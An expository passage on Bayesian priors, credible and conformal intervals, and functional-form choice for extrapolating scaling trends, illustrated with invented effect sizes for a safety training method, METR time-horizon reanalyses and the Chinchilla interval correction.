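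The half-normal, exponential and half-Cauchy all peak at zero. According to the blog post, the half-normal and exponential are about equally good choices, but the half-Cauchy is unsuitable because simulations from it often produce wildly implausible data. However, getting the scale wrong matters less with a heavier tail.

The gamma and log-normal densities approach zero as the slope approaches zero. *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* explains that a gamma prior with shape 2 keeps the most likely value away from zero but still allows values very close to it if the data favour them. Ruling out those values requires a stronger prior, and to choose one the analyst has to know roughly how large the parameter is.

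A strong prior of that kind can assume the growth the team wants to test for. Suppose the team uses a log-normal prior centred on a slope of 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in the logarithm. This prior gives slopes below 0.1 a probability of only 1.4%. After the data are included, that probability is still only about 4%, and the forecast at 1 trillion parameters is 1.07, even though the measured effects drift downwards. A reader who sees that the posterior lies well above zero might mistake this for a finding. Using such a prior requires separate evidence that the effect grows by at least some minimum amount. The blog post considers excluding zero to make the software run faster, but that isn't a good enough reason when the question is whether the effect grows at all.

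### Checking what a prior predicts

It is hard to judge whether 0.2 is a sensible scale for a slope in log-odds, so it helps to put the prior on a quantity with a practical meaning, here the change in the effect for each tenfold increase in model size. A slope of 0.1 means that the method cuts the odds of the unwanted behaviour by a further 10% with each tenfold increase, and a slope of 1 means a further 63%.

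The team can then run a *prior predictive check* by drawing many slopes from the prior, working out what each implies at 1 trillion parameters, and judging whether those results are believable. In the table, the untreated rate is 20% and the effect at the centre of the tested range is 0.5, a value the team could have guessed before testing. If the effect stayed at 0.5, the treated rate would be 13%.

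| Scale of the half-normal prior | Median treated rate at 1 trillion | Lowest tenth of simulations fall below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 10.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | 6.6% | 2.3% |
| 1 | 3.2% | 0.4% |

With a scale of 1, one simulated method in ten cuts the rate from 20% to below 0.4%. The team should reject this prior unless it believes that a method that nearly halves the odds of the behaviour in today's models has a one-in-ten chance of almost eliminating it in larger ones. A flat prior from 0 to 10 is far worse, because half of its simulated methods leave a rate of about two in a million or less.

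*justify my love* recommends a prior whose simulated data are slightly more varied than the plausible data. Its reasoning uses a thought experiment in which we draw parameter values from the prior, simulate a data set from each, and keep only the values whose simulated data match the real data. The values we keep are draws from the posterior. If most simulated data sets are absurd, the real data have to rule out a great many parameter values, which four noisy points can't do.

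The check should cover all parameters at once and use the original units, because priors that look harmless separately can be unreasonable in combination. Lemoine (2019), in *Moving beyond noninformative priors*, shows that a wide prior in log-odds is far from neutral about the rate. If the team gave the untreated log-odds a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation 10, the prior probability of a rate below 5% or above 95% would be 77%.

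The team should choose its main prior before it looks at the measured effects, since the table of forecasts makes it easy to pick the scale that gives a convenient answer. It should then report results for several other priors. *A tutorial on Bayesian multi-model linear regression with BAS and JASP* describes the usual approach of keeping the same family of priors and varying the width. Reporting the scale at which a decision would change is also useful. For example, if the team needs a forecast of at least 0.8 to rely on the method, the method passes only with a scale above about 0.2.

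Some analysts instead try narrower and narrower priors and keep the narrowest one that leaves the result unchanged. Lemoine points out that this only finds the narrowest uninformative prior. On the invented data, this method would probably lead to a scale of about 1, which gives the least believable predictions in the table.

Any prior centred on zero or peaking there can make a steep trend look too shallow. In Lemoine's simulated regressions, such priors reduced the exaggeration of weak effects in small, noisy data sets but sometimes made strong effects look too weak. If the team's method improves rapidly with scale, a fit to four points with a prior scale of 0.1 will hide most of the improvement. Underestimating the trend may be safer than overestimating it when a team is deciding whether to rely on a safety method, but it is riskier when an evaluator is forecasting a dangerous capability.

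### Priors from earlier methods

Results from similar methods are a better basis for the prior than general plausibility. Suppose the team had used the same design to test six earlier training methods on other model families, so that each slope had a standard error of 0.27, and the slopes were 0.45, −0.25, 0.20, 0.50, −0.10 and 0.10.

The measured slopes have an average of 0.15 and a variance of 0.088. Measurement noise alone would produce a variance of 0.072, which leaves 0.016 for real differences between methods, or a standard deviation of 0.13. The average has a standard error of 0.12. Combining this error with the spread between methods gives a normal prior for the next method's slope with a mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.18.

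This prior gives a 20% probability to a negative slope. After the team's four measurements, the posterior mean is 0.06, the forecast is 0.68, and the probability of a negative slope is 35%. The forecast is close to that of the narrowest half-normal prior, but because this prior doesn't constrain the sign, the team could still change its mind about the direction of the trend.

A hierarchical model, with methods in place of groups of test items, does all this in one step. It also accounts for the uncertainty about how much methods differ, which is large: with only six earlier slopes, the true standard deviation between methods could be anything from zero to about 0.7. That standard deviation therefore needs its own prior, and the blog post recommends one that peaks at zero for this kind of parameter.

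The earlier methods also have to be comparable with the new one. Six prompting techniques provide little evidence about a training method, and six variants of one idea provide an amount of evidence closer to one result than to six. If the team dropped methods that failed on small models, or knows mainly about methods that people thought worth publishing, the average slope may be too high.

### METR's accidental prior

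A prior can affect published results without anyone having chosen it. METR's accidental prior, the penalty whose removal in March 2026 cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%, acted on β, the steepness of each model's success curve. METR's software had chosen the curve that maximized

C × log-likelihood − β²

with C set to 10, which pulled β towards zero. METR made the correction by raising C to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible.

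The penalty applied only to the steepness, β, but it also changed the horizons. Suppose a strong model solves 80% of two-hour tasks and the suite has few longer ones. The curve reaches 50% at 8 hours if β is 1, but at 9.3 hours if β is 0.9, because it falls more slowly. For a weak model that solves 20% of two-minute tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from 30 seconds to 26. The actual error likewise tended to lengthen the 50% horizons of strong models and shorten those of weak ones, which made progress look faster than it was.

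The prior also pulled β towards the wrong value. Zero is a sensible centre for the team's slope because a constant effect is plausible, but for METR's curves, β = 0 would mean that a model is as likely to solve a task that takes a person 20 hours as one that takes a minute.

METR then tried pulling each model's steepness towards the average steepness of all the models, as a hierarchical prior would. It tested this by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The predictions improved as the pull got stronger, and they were best when every model had the same steepness. With a shared steepness, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours instead of about 12. The models may still differ in steepness, but the noise from estimating each one separately apparently outweighed the benefit.

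### Asking people for an effect size

If there are no comparable earlier results, the team has to rely on judgement. Gelman, Krefman and colleagues (2026), in *Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation*, argue that the usual sources for a guess are all either too optimistic or too noisy. Published effects are inflated because significant results are more likely to be published, and experts rely on that literature and on their own hopes. A pilot study is usually too small to help. In one of their examples, a pilot with 200 patients gives an estimated benefit of 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 4. If the true benefit is 1 point, a main study planned around the pilot would need 16 times as many people as its designers thought.

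They also describe a doctor who planned a trial with 126 patients because he expected a drug to raise survival by 25 percentage points. He called this estimate conservative, though he accepted that the drug might not work at all. Gelman and colleagues point out that an average benefit of 25 points means the drug saves a quarter of the patients, or more if it also kills some.

Their remedy is to think about how the effect varies between individuals before guessing the average. An analyst starts with the effect X that the treatment would have when it works as intended. Real effects might range from zero to X, which they approximate with a normal distribution centred on X/2 with a standard deviation of X/2. Some people won't respond at all, and as a default for direct interventions they suggest half. The expected average effect is then

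(1 − 0.5) × X/2 = X/4

The method was designed for people in a study, but the team could apply it to slopes, with model families in place of people. Suppose the team thinks that, where the mechanism works as intended, the effect grows by 0.4 with each tenfold increase in size. The expected average slope is then 0.1. A half-normal prior with that mean has a scale of 0.125 and gives a forecast of 0.73. If the team had treated 0.4 as the expected slope, the scale would have been 0.5 and the forecast 0.89.

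The same exercise casts doubt on the sign constraint. The method's normal distribution has 16% of its probability below zero, so the effect would weaken with scale in about one in six of the families where the mechanism has any influence.

There is little evidence for this method. Gelman and colleagues tried it in interviews with three researchers, who all liked it, but didn't test whether it made their guesses more accurate. The researchers could easily describe the people with the largest and smallest effects but struggled with those in between. One of them arrived at an average that he found implausible. The division by four also depends on the assumed share of non-responders. Still, the method gives people a specific reason to lower their first guess, and those who built the intervention are the most likely to need one.

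### A prior learned from synthetic curves

A prior is easy to choose for a single slope but harder for a whole scaling curve, which can bend, level off or change direction. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) uses a program that generates realistic curves, and the distribution of those curves serves as the prior in place of an explicit formula. A neural network trained on 1.6 million of these curves learns to predict the rest of a curve from its early part, as a probability distribution. Given a real curve, it produces a forecast in a single pass, without the slow sampling that Bayesian methods often need.

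The curves show a model's error, so a fall means improvement. There are three kinds:

- curves that fall throughout, following one of two variants of a power law
- curves that fall throughout but change shape at one to three random points
- curves that fall, rise and fall again, as in double descent

These curves assume that if the error is falling at the end of the part the network sees, it keeps falling without another change of shape. If the error is rising at that point, they assume it eventually turns down again. Lee and colleagues chose the first assumption because a change with no earlier sign in the data is almost impossible to predict, and allowing for one would make every forecast very vague.

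They compared the network with ordinary fits of five formulas (four power laws and a "broken" power law that joins several segments), with Bayesian fits of the same five, and with LC-PFN, an earlier network of the same type trained on learning curves, which track progress during training. The table gives the typical error on a logarithmic scale, where 0.03 is about 3%.

| Real curves | New network | Best alternative |
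|---|---|---|
| Image classification (72 curves) | 0.028 | 0.041 (broken power law) |
| Language tasks and small language models (44) | 0.019 | 0.022 (broken power law) |
| Larger collection of language models (192) | 0.027 | 0.029 (LC-PFN) |
| Double descent (16) | 0.034 | 0.047 (broken power law) |

The network's probabilities were also better on average in most comparisons. However, LC-PFN scored very slightly higher on the larger collection of language models, and a Bayesian fit of one power-law formula had better-calibrated probabilities on the image curves.

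Lee and colleagues also trained versions of the network on simpler sets of curves, which shows how much the prior matters. When the training curves included only one power-law variant and no changes of shape, the error on image curves was 0.064 instead of 0.028. Adding curves that rise in the middle reduced the error on double descent from 0.051 to 0.033, but raised it on the language curves from 0.015 to 0.019. The language curves are simple and don't reverse, so allowing for a reversal made their forecasts worse.

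The network failed on a double-descent curve when it was given only the first falling stretch, as expected from its training. The comparison may also somewhat overstate its performance, because Lee and colleagues adjusted the prior by hand until the simulated curves looked like real ones from various fields, and they don't say whether those real curves were separate from the test curves.

The team couldn't use this network directly, because an intervention effect can be negative and doesn't have to follow a power law. The team could write its own program to simulate effect curves, but would have little except the six earlier slopes to base the program on. With four noisy points as input, the forecast would still depend mostly on how fast the simulated effects grew.

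## Stating the uncertainty of the slope and the forecast

A forecast for the trillion-parameter model needs a range as well as a number, and "the 95% interval" can mean several ranges. An interval for the slope covers the change in the effect per unit of scale. An interval for the fitted curve covers the effect at one chosen scale, averaged over training runs. A prediction interval covers the result of a new measurement at that scale, including its random error. For the unconstrained line, the slope's interval is −0.69 to 0.37. The other two intervals depend on how far the chosen scale is from the data.

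### How the error grows with distance

On the centred scale, the forecast is the fitted level m̂ at x = 0.75 plus the fitted slope b̂ times the distance d from there. The errors in m̂ and b̂ are independent, so their variances add:

Var(forecast) = Var(m̂) + d² · Var(b̂) = σ²/n + σ²d²/S

Here σ is the standard error of one measurement (0.3), n is the number of measurements (4), and S is the sum of the squared distances between the tested scales and their centre (1.25). At 1 trillion parameters d is 2.25, so the variance is 0.0225 + 0.3645 = 0.387 and the standard error is 0.62. The 95% interval for the fitted curve is 0.19 ± 1.22, or −1.03 to 1.41. If the untreated rate is 20%, the method would raise it to 41% at the low end of the interval and lower it to 6% at the high end.

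For a new measurement, the team adds that measurement's own variance, which is another 0.09 if the test has the same design.

| Model size | Forecast | 95% interval, fitted curve | 95% interval, new measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 billion (the centre) | 0.55 | 0.26 to 0.84 | −0.11 to 1.21 |
| 32 billion | 0.43 | −0.06 to 0.92 | −0.34 to 1.20 |
| 100 billion | 0.35 | −0.37 to 1.07 | −0.58 to 1.28 |
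| 1 trillion | 0.19 | −1.03 to 1.41 | −1.16 to 1.54 |
| 10 trillion | 0.03 | −1.70 to 1.76 | −1.80 to 1.86 |

The last column is for comparison with a later test result. But the team may care most about the true effect in the single trillion-parameter model it will train. That effect differs from the curve because training runs vary, but it contains no testing error. With a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs, its interval is −1.10 to 1.48.

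At 1 trillion parameters, uncertainty in the slope accounts for 94% of the curve's variance, and each further tenfold increase in size adds about 0.26 to the standard error. Forecasts of time horizons also widen with distance. Kwa and colleagues reported a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time, which implies that time horizons grow by a factor of 2.9 to 4.6 in one year and 8 to 21 in two.

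By the same formula, repeating all four tests with new items and new training runs would lower the standard error at 1 trillion parameters from 0.62 to 0.44. Adding a single test at 100 billion parameters instead would lower it to 0.40, because it would extend the range of model sizes tested.

A shaded band on a chart often shows only the uncertainty in the fitted curve. Zhao and Ren illustrate loss forecasts with a 90% band around synthetic runs. The band is for the average log excess loss, and it assumes that the power law is correct and the loss floor is known. Estimating the floor from the same runs would add uncertainty, because errors in the floor are correlated with errors in the slope. The intervals for the invented data likewise assume that a straight line is the correct model.

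A team that publishes an uncentred line, a + b·x, should also publish the covariance of a and b. A reader who treated the errors in a and b as independent would calculate the standard error at 1 trillion parameters as 0.84 instead of 0.62.

### When zero is the boundary

With the sign constraint and a flat prior, the posterior for the slope is a normal curve cut off at zero. Its *equal-tailed* 95% interval, which leaves out 2.5% at each end, is 0.006 to 0.50. The constraint keeps such an interval above zero whatever the data, as with Jensen's mercury estimate, so an interval that excludes zero is not evidence that the effect grows.

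The interval gets narrower as the data contradict the constraint more strongly. If the fitted slope had been −1.0, nearly four standard errors below zero, the equal-tailed interval would be 0.002 to 0.23. A reader who saw only this interval might think the team had measured a small positive slope precisely, when the measurements were almost incompatible with the constraint.

How such data affect the interval depends on the assumed error distribution. *On the frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible intervals for lower bounded means* (Marchand, Strawderman and colleagues, 2008) shows that with normal errors, the upper end shrinks towards zero as the estimate falls further below it. With Laplace errors, which have heavier tails, the interval is the same for every negative estimate. With Student's t errors, which have still heavier tails, the upper end grows without limit. Very large errors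 are fairly common under that distribution, so an estimate far below zero is weak evidence about the slope.

Their results are for *highest-density* intervals, which contain the values where the posterior is highest. For the invented data, the 95% highest-density interval is 0 to 0.43. It includes zero, where the posterior peaks, so it is less likely to mislead than the equal-tailed interval.

### Coverage near the boundary

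A credible interval holds 95% of the posterior, but that does not guarantee 95% coverage over repeated data sets. The difference matters to particle physicists, among others, who often estimate quantities that cannot be negative. Marchand and Strawderman (2006), in *On the behavior of Bayesian credible intervals for some restricted parameter space*, prove a lower limit on the coverage of highest-density intervals that hold a share 1 − α of the posterior:

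coverage > (1 − α) / (1 + α)

For 95% intervals, α is 0.05 and the limit is 90.5%. Roe and Woodroofe had already proved this limit for normal errors with a known standard error. The proof uses the fact that the interval, before it is cut at zero, extends equally far on either side of the estimate, by at least 1.67 standard errors. The interval therefore contains the true value whenever the estimate is within 1.67 standard errors of it, which happens 90.5% of the time.

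Marchand and colleagues later raised the lower limit on coverage to 1 − 3α/2, or 92.5%. They also found where coverage is lowest, which in the invented example is at a true slope of 0.90, or 3.3 standard errors above zero. At that slope, the whole interval lies above the true value 2.5% of the time and below it 4.8% of the time, so coverage is 92.7%. The interval falls below the true value more often because the constraint lowers its upper end when the estimate is near zero. Closer to the boundary, coverage exceeds the nominal 95%, reaching 95.2% when the true slope is exactly zero.

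Both limits assume that the estimate's error distribution is symmetric with a single peak, and that the prior is flat above the boundary. The 92.5% limit also assumes a known standard error and a log-concave error density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upwards. Normal and Laplace distributions are log-concave, but Student's t is not. The 90.5% limit also holds for normal errors with an unknown standard error, and Marchand and colleagues mention numerical evidence that the 92.5% limit may hold in that case too. The team's slope meets all the conditions if the straight-line model is correct, the errors are normal and each measurement's standard error is 0.3.

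The table compares the coverage of three 95% intervals in the invented design. The last column uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1.

| True slope | Flat prior, highest-density | Flat prior, equal-tailed | Half-normal prior, highest-density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.2% | 0% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 95.7% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.2 | 97.3% | 97.1% | 51% |
| 0.3 | 97.3% | 97.4% | Below 0.1% |
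| 0.9 | 92.7% | 95.2% | Nearly 0% |

The equal-tailed interval never contains zero, so it always misses the true slope when the effect is constant. At a true slope of 0.01, its coverage is still only 57%. *On Bayesian credible sets in restricted parameter space problems and lower bounds* (Marchand and Strawderman, 2018) extends the 90.5% guarantee to a wider class of intervals, including some for skewed errors. But every interval in that class has to start at zero when the estimate is low, so the guarantee does not apply to the equal-tailed interval.

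The half-normal prior gives much worse coverage at larger slopes. The proofs rely on a flat prior, under which the posterior, before the cut at zero, has the same shape and width as the distribution of the estimate's error. An informative prior makes the posterior narrower and pulls it towards the values the prior favours. The interval nearly always covers the true slope if it is close to those values, but almost always ends too low if the true slope is 0.3, because four noisy points are too little data to outweigh the prior. Averaged over slopes drawn from the prior, coverage is exactly 95%, so trusting the interval requires trusting the prior.

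None of these guarantees applies if the constraint is wrong. When the true slope is negative, all three intervals have zero coverage.

Feldman and Cousins's method, which physicists use, collects every permitted slope that a likelihood-ratio test does not reject. Its intervals have exact coverage as long as the constraint is true, but Marchand and Strawderman (2006) note that they are quite short when the estimate is low. The method gives 0 to 0.38 for the invented data and would give 0 to 0.09 for a fitted slope of −1.0. An interval with exact coverage can therefore look precise even when the data conflict with the constraint.

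### What to report instead

For a constrained slope, the upper bound is more informative than the lower bound, because the data limit the upper bound while the constraint fixes the lower one. The team can report that, given the constraint and a flat prior, the slope is below 0.43 with 95% probability. It should also report that only 28% of the unconstrained posterior satisfies the constraint, because the upper bound would also be lower if the data strongly contradicted the constraint.

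The team can also report the probability that the slope is large enough to matter. At a slope of 0.2, the method cuts the odds of the unwanted behaviour by a further 18% with each tenfold increase in size. For the forecast, the threshold is the smallest effect that would justify relying on the method. The table uses 0.4, which lowers a 20% rate to 14%. Both columns use flat priors.

| Quantity | Either sign allowed | Slope cannot be negative |
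|---|---|---|
| Mean slope | −0.16 | 0.17 |
| 95% interval for the slope | −0.69 to 0.37 | 0 to 0.43 |
| Probability of a slope above 0.2 | 9% | 33% |
| Mean effect at 1 trillion parameters | 0.19 | 0.92 |
| 95% interval for that effect | −1.03 to 1.41 | 0.41 to 1.72 |
| Probability that it exceeds 0.4 | 37% | 98% |

The constraint raises the probability that the method will work well enough from 37% to 98% without any new measurement. If the team reported only the right-hand column, readers would probably think the added confidence came from the experiment. Printing both columns side by side lets them see that it came from the constraint.

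If the team uses an informative prior, it should also report the prior probability that the slope exceeds the threshold. Under a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.2, the probability of a slope above 0.2 falls from 32% before the measurements to 15% after them. The equal-tailed interval still excludes zero, even though the data have made a substantial rise less likely.

### Bootstrap intervals that are too narrow

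Many evaluators avoid variance formulas by resampling their data points, refitting the trend each time and reporting the spread of the results. This method, called the bootstrap, can be badly wrong with only a few points. The four invented measurements allow 256 equally likely resamples. Four of these contain only one model size, so they have no slope. The slopes of the rest have a standard deviation of 0.12, and the middle 95% run from −0.40 to 0.20. The correct standard error is 0.27, and the correct 95% interval is −0.69 to 0.37.

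The bootstrap estimates the noise only from the scatter of the points, as does a regression program that ignores the known errors, and that scatter is unusually small here. For the regression, multiplying the standard error of 0.085 by 4.30 instead of 1.96, as is appropriate for four points and two fitted parameters, partly compensates and gives an interval of −0.53 to 0.21. A better bootstrap for the team would simulate each measurement again with its known error of 0.3, which would reproduce the standard error of 0.27.

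Readers also have to check what an error bar includes. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained small language-model networks to predict random walks on graphs and gave each fitted scaling exponent a 95% bootstrap interval. They also averaged the exponents of several fits, in one case getting 1.03 with a standard deviation of 0.13. That standard deviation describes only the differences between fits and, as they point out, leaves out the uncertainty within each fit.

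### The Chinchilla intervals

A well-known case of implausibly narrow intervals comes from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022. They trained over 400 language models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens (pieces of text), and E the loss floor. Here α is an exponent, not the miss rate of an interval. The fitted exponents determine how to divide a larger compute budget: the best model size grows as compute raised to the power β/(α + β). Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for this power.

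Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. They refitted the formula to 4,000 bootstrap samples and found a standard error of 0.018 for the power, which implies an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, or 50 times as wide as the published one. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required about 2,500 times as much data, or some 600,000 training runs.

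The cause was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over the data points instead of summing them, which made the numbers so small that the optimizer stopped before it reached the best fit. It did the same on every bootstrap sample, so the parameters hardly moved from their starting values and all the refits agreed. Agreement between refits is therefore a good sign only if each one has converged, which an analyst can check by rerunning each from different starting values.

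The early stopping also distorted the estimate. Besiroglu and colleagues' best fit gives a power of 0.513 and an optimal ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, in line with how DeepMind trained the Chinchilla model. The published fit implied about 70. The corrected law still leaves a wide range at large scales, from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for a model trained with 10^26 operations.

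They had left out five outlier runs, which had very little training data for their model size. Including these runs raised their standard error for the power from 0.018 to 0.032 but barely changed the estimate.

Rounding caused a further error. The published text gave β as 0.28, but the unrounded value was 0.2849. At 100 billion tokens, this difference makes the data term B/D^β about 13% too large. An evaluator who publishes a fitted law for others to extrapolate should therefore give more digits than the standard errors alone would justify.

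### Conformal intervals

Even a working bootstrap measures only how much the fitted curve would vary. Bryant and Liu (2026) argue in *Practical Scaling Laws* that it therefore understates the uncertainty of a prediction. Adding runs narrows the bootstrap interval, but a new result still has its own noise, and a wrong formula still biases the prediction.

In one example, they trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, fitted the Chinchilla formula to the runs that used less compute, and predicted the losses of the tenth that used the most. The typical error in log loss was 0.331, which means predictions were off by a factor of about 1.4. Across 200 bootstrap refits, the middle 95% of these errors ran only from 0.328 to 0.334, so the refits agreed closely even though their predictions were far off.

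Bryant and Liu recommend *conformal prediction*, which bases the interval on how far past predictions missed. To build an interval for a more expensive run, they proceed as follows:

1. Sort the existing runs by compute.
2. Fit the formula to the cheapest 40% and predict the losses of all the others.
3. Record each error as the log of the predicted loss minus the log of the actual loss.
4. Move the cut up by 5 percentage points and repeat, up to 85%.

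For a 90% interval, they find the values q₋ and q₊ that leave about 5% of the recorded errors below and above. If the formula, fitted to all the runs, predicts a loss of L̂ for the new run, the interval is

L̂ · exp(−q₊) to L̂ · exp(−q₋)

If q₋ is −0.02 and q₊ is 0.05, the formula has more often predicted too high a loss than too low, and a prediction of 2.00 gets an interval of 1.90 to 2.04. Unlike a bootstrap interval, this one widens if the formula fits poorly. Bryant and Liu applied four formulas to small models trained on children's stories. These models were hard to fit, and every formula got wider intervals than on the Chinchilla data.

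The method requires *exchangeability*, meaning that the error on the new run must behave like one more draw from the same collection as the recorded errors. It doesn't require normal errors or even a correct formula. If an analyst recorded errors on randomly chosen runs, most of those errors would come from predictions between known points, which are easier than extrapolations. Bryant and Liu therefore calibrate on errors from predicting larger runs from smaller ones, as the forecast does.

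This makes exchangeability more plausible but can't guarantee it, because the new run lies outside the range of the earlier ones. The analyst still has to assume that the formula's errors beyond the data will be about as large as its errors within them. If the trend bends just after the largest run, the recorded errors won't reflect it. These errors also aren't independent, since errors from the same fit tend to have the same sign and the largest runs contribute errors at every cut.

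The conformal interval also has the same relative width however far the forecast extrapolates. A run with twice the compute of the largest tested run would get the same q₋ and q₊ as one with a thousand times its compute, whereas the standard error from the variance formula grows with distance. An analyst who uses conformal intervals should therefore choose cuts so that the past predictions extrapolate about as far as the real forecast.

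Bryant and Liu applied the method to seven large language models that used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute as any of the 400 smaller models in the data. Their formula, which extends Chinchilla's to repeated training data, predicted losses close to the actual ones, with narrow intervals. The Chinchilla formula's predictions were too high and had wider intervals. The furthest of the seven was 0.7 units of scale beyond the data, about half as far as the team's forecast, though the team measures scale in parameters rather than compute.

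The team could not use the method on its four effects because they yield only three prediction errors. Fitting the first two points and predicting the other two gives an error of −0.3 for each, and fitting the first three gives an error of 0.1 for the last. Bryant and Liu's rule needs at least 19 errors for a 90% interval and 39 for a 95% one. Conformal intervals are more practical for a developer with dozens or hundreds of small training runs than for an evaluator with only a handful.

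## Extrapolating beyond the measured range

The intervals in the last section assume that the fitted line continues unchanged past 32 billion parameters. If it doesn't, a trend with the right sign and an excellent fit can still give an absurd forecast. This is easiest to see with a quantity that has a known limit. Suppose the team's four models also took a capability test and scored 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% (also invented numbers), each with a standard error of 3 points.

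A straight line through the scores rises by 20 points with each tenfold increase in model size, so it predicts 90% at 1 trillion parameters and 110% at 10 trillion. A score of 110% is impossible, and the 90% prediction comes from the same line, even though it looks reasonable. The table compares the line with three other *functional forms*, or families of curves, that cannot exceed 100%.

| Functional form | Largest miss on the four scores | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 10 trillion |
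|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in the score | 0 points | 70% | 90% | 110% |
| Straight line in log-odds | 0.4 points | 70% | 84% | 92% |
| Power law in the error rate | 1.2 points | 66% | 77% | 84% |
| Log-odds line with a ceiling of 75% | 0.9 points | 66% | 72% | 74% |

Every curve passes well within the measurement error of every score, so the data give no reason to prefer one curve over another. Their forecasts differ by at most 5 points at 100 billion parameters but by 18 points at 1 trillion.

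### What each form assumes

With each tenfold increase in size, the line in log-odds multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.3, and the power law removes 31% of the remaining errors. The two have similar effects near a score of 50%. At high scores, multiplying the odds by 2.3 removes more than half of the remaining errors, so the line in log-odds predicts higher scores than the power law.

The saturating curve would be right if a quarter of the test items had faulty answer keys or needed tools the models lack. The team can't tell from the four scores whether such a ceiling exists, because ceilings of 75% and 100% both fit them to within a point. But once the curve nears its ceiling, the forecast depends almost entirely on where that ceiling is. A slope fitted before the curve flattens will therefore overshoot, however precisely the team measures it.

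A broken power law allows the trend to change at some size d. With X for model size, the version with one break is

error rate = A · X^(−c₀) · (1 + (X/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

The exponent is c₀ well below d and c₀ + c₁ well above it, and f sets how gradual the change is. If d is far beyond the largest tested model, the last factor stays close to 1 for every measurement. The data therefore carry no information about c₁, and the forecast past the break depends entirely on the prior.

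A more flexible formula doesn't always predict better, even when there are enough data to fit it. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fitted both a simple and a broken power law to benchmark accuracy, then predicted the accuracy of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Both laws had average errors below 3 points. The simple law was slightly more accurate overall and depended less on where the fitting range ended, though the broken law was more accurate in some cases. The choice of formula can matter more for loss. In *Predictable Scale* (2025), a new formula called Farseer had an average error of 0.50% on larger models and data sets, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula.

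### METR's trend under four shapes

METR's time horizons pose the same problem with real data. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyses them with an *item-response model*, the kind of model educational testers use to score exams. With P for the chance that AI model j solves task i,

log(P / (1 − P)) = aᵢ (θⱼ − bᵢ)

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the task's difficulty. The task's discrimination, aᵢ, is high if the task cleanly separates strong models from weak ones. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of the human working time tᵢ, plus a random deviation for each task:

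bᵢ = α + κ log tᵢ + εᵢ

METR's own curve has no such deviation, but tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult for AI models as an average task about 4.7 times as long.

METR fits each model's horizon first and the trend afterwards. The post fits everything at once, with ability depending on release date plus a random deviation for each model. It tries four shapes for the trend. Ability is on a logarithmic time scale, so a straight line means the horizon grows exponentially. A quadratic allows growth to accelerate, a power law in time can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off.

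All four shapes fit about equally well. The post scores each one by the log-probability it gives to observations left out of the fit, and the totals differ by at most about 6 points. This test leaves out single observations from the existing range, so it mostly measures interpolation and would barely penalize a shape whose predictions for 2028 are wrong.

| Shape | Mean date, one-month horizon | Mean date, 125-year horizon | 95% interval for 125 years |
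|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never | None |

The post uses a horizon of 125 years because it treats that as the point at which an AI could automate coding in the AI Futures Project's forecasts. That horizon is thousands of times longer than any task in METR's suite. Going from one month to 125 years is a 1,500-fold increase, or 10.6 doublings. These take nearly four years under the linear shape, where the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, and about two years under the quadratic, where each doubling is shorter than the one before.

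The interval for the linear shape doesn't include the quadratic's mean date. Each interval is calculated as if its own shape were correct, so none covers the uncertainty about which shape is correct. The intervals are also too narrow because the post treats the noisy human task times as exact.

The post also tried a curve on which the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date. The posterior for that date hardly moved from the prior. A simple calculation shows why such dates are so hard to estimate. Suppose the next doubling takes 4.3 months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time for 18 doublings is then

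4.3 × (1 − r^18) / (1 − r) months

or simply 18 × 4.3 months if r is 1. With r = 1, this is about six and a half years. With r = 0.9 it is three years, and the horizon becomes infinite after 43 months. With r = 1.05 it is ten years. Over five doublings, an r of 0.9 makes the last one about a third shorter than the first, which is easy to miss when single measurements are uncertain by a factor of two. One of the main authors of METR's original paper reports a similar sensitivity in the AI Futures Project's model. One parameter for how quickly growth accelerates can move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

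### Replies from METR's side

A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. The post's author, who had used only the newer data set, then refitted the four shapes to all the data. The scores now differed by at most about 3 points. But no single smooth curve follows the longer series well, because it has a visible kink shortly before Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

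A reader of the post later fitted two straight segments and found a bend in early 2024, with ability rising more than seven times as fast afterwards. A method that weights fits by how well they predict left-out data gave the bent line 64% of the weight and the straight line 36%. The reader described this as a slight preference for the bent line, since the two fitted almost equally well.

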